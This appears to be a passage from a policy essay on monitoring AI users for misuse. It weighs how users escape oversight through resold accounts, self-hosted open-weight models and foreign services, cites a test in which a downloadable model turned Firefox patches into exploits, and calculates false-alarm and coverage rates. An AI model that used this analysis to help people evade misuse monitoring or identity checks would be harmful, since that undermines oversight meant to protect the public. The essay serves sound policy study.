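A model can also be dangerous without being the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

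Developers can reduce this danger without monitoring users by limiting what a model can do before they publish it. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by weakening the model's ability to write working attack code. Every copy has this limit, but a skilled user can retrain a downloaded model and may recover some of the lost ability. Moonshot also cannot withdraw the copies if it misjudged the risk.

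### Who can still see the user

Users who leave do not all disappear from view.

| Where the user goes | What the original developer sees | Who else could monitor the use |
|---|---|---|
| A resold account on the same model | Requests and answers, under somebody else's name | The reseller |
| A downloadable model run by a hosting company | Nothing | The hosting company, including requests and answers |
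| A downloadable model on rented machines | Nothing | The cloud provider, though confidential computing can hide the content |
| A foreign developer's service | Nothing | That developer and possibly its government |
| A downloadable model on the user's own machines | Nothing | Probably nobody |

A user who buys a resold account avoids the identity check, but a misuse classifier can still recognise a dangerous request and let the developer close the account. The police would then have the name the account was opened under, which may be invented or belong to an innocent person.

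Hosting companies could become a new chokepoint for monitoring, because many people who want a downloadable model would rather pay a company to run it than manage 20 chips themselves. Congress could give American hosts the same duties as developers. Foreign hosts are much harder to regulate, even when they use American chips, because the November rule controls who gets access to the chips, not what they ask a model. A user who chooses a foreign service for privacy may end up under another government's surveillance instead.

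Criminals are already using some of these alternatives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not say how many attackers used each or how many had switched to them to escape monitoring, and low prices could explain much of the shift.

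### Careless attackers and lawful users

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it does not have to catch everyone. Avoiding it takes effort and often means using a worse model, and many dangerous people do not bother. Najibullah Zazi used ordinary email, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT.

The NCSC's findings partly support this. The agency said the AI-driven attacks were noisy and easy to detect, so evidently many of these attackers are not very careful, though it said future tools might be stealthier. But the noise was on victims' networks, so it does not show that an AI developer would have noticed the attackers. The agency also thought ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

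The burden on lawful users is easier to work out. In the earlier example, 100 conversations in a billion were dangerous. Suppose the filter is the same, and monitoring drives 80 of those 100 to other services while almost everyone else stays.

Correct flags: 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

False alarms: about 1,000,000, as before

About one flag in 50,000 would then be correct, down from one in 10,100. The filter would be just as accurate and would wrongly flag lawful users as often as before, but the police would learn of about a fifth as many dangerous people. The 20 who stayed would probably be the least careful, and perhaps the least capable.

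Besides producing flags, monitoring would have protected the public if the 80 who left had to use a model too weak to help them, even though it identified none of them. If the alternative was good enough for their purpose, monitoring would have done little except move them out of sight. The outcome could differ between a weapon that only the newest models can help design and a fraud that a year-old model can help commit.

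Lawful users can also leave monitored providers. A hospital or law firm that handles confidential material may prefer to run a model on its own machines, even if it has nothing to hide from the police. Such customers have less reason to leave a provider that blocks dangerous answers than one that secretly reports conversations.

### When partial coverage is enough

Partial coverage works well against harms that add up. If a developer stops 90 per cent of the people using its model for fraud, and few of them succeed elsewhere, it prevents most of the losses. It works poorly when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that ten groups independently try to build a weapon capable of killing millions, and that monitoring has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is:

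0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At least one of the ten groups would get through about 65 per cent of the time. Monitoring would still be worth having, since all ten might succeed without it. But a government would also need controls that apply whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

A lead of a few months can be enough for defence. If the best closed model is the first to find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can restrict access to the model while companies find and fix such flaws in their own products. The Firefox test shows that those companies must also deliver fixes quickly, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to anyone with a capable downloadable model.

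Partial coverage is also enough to investigate a known suspect who has used a mainstream account, and to watch large developers, since a company training a leading model cannot easily hide tens of thousands of chips or do without them. If the target is an unknown, patient attacker who needs only a published model, requiring American developers to scan every prompt would miss that attacker while examining almost everyone else's prompts.
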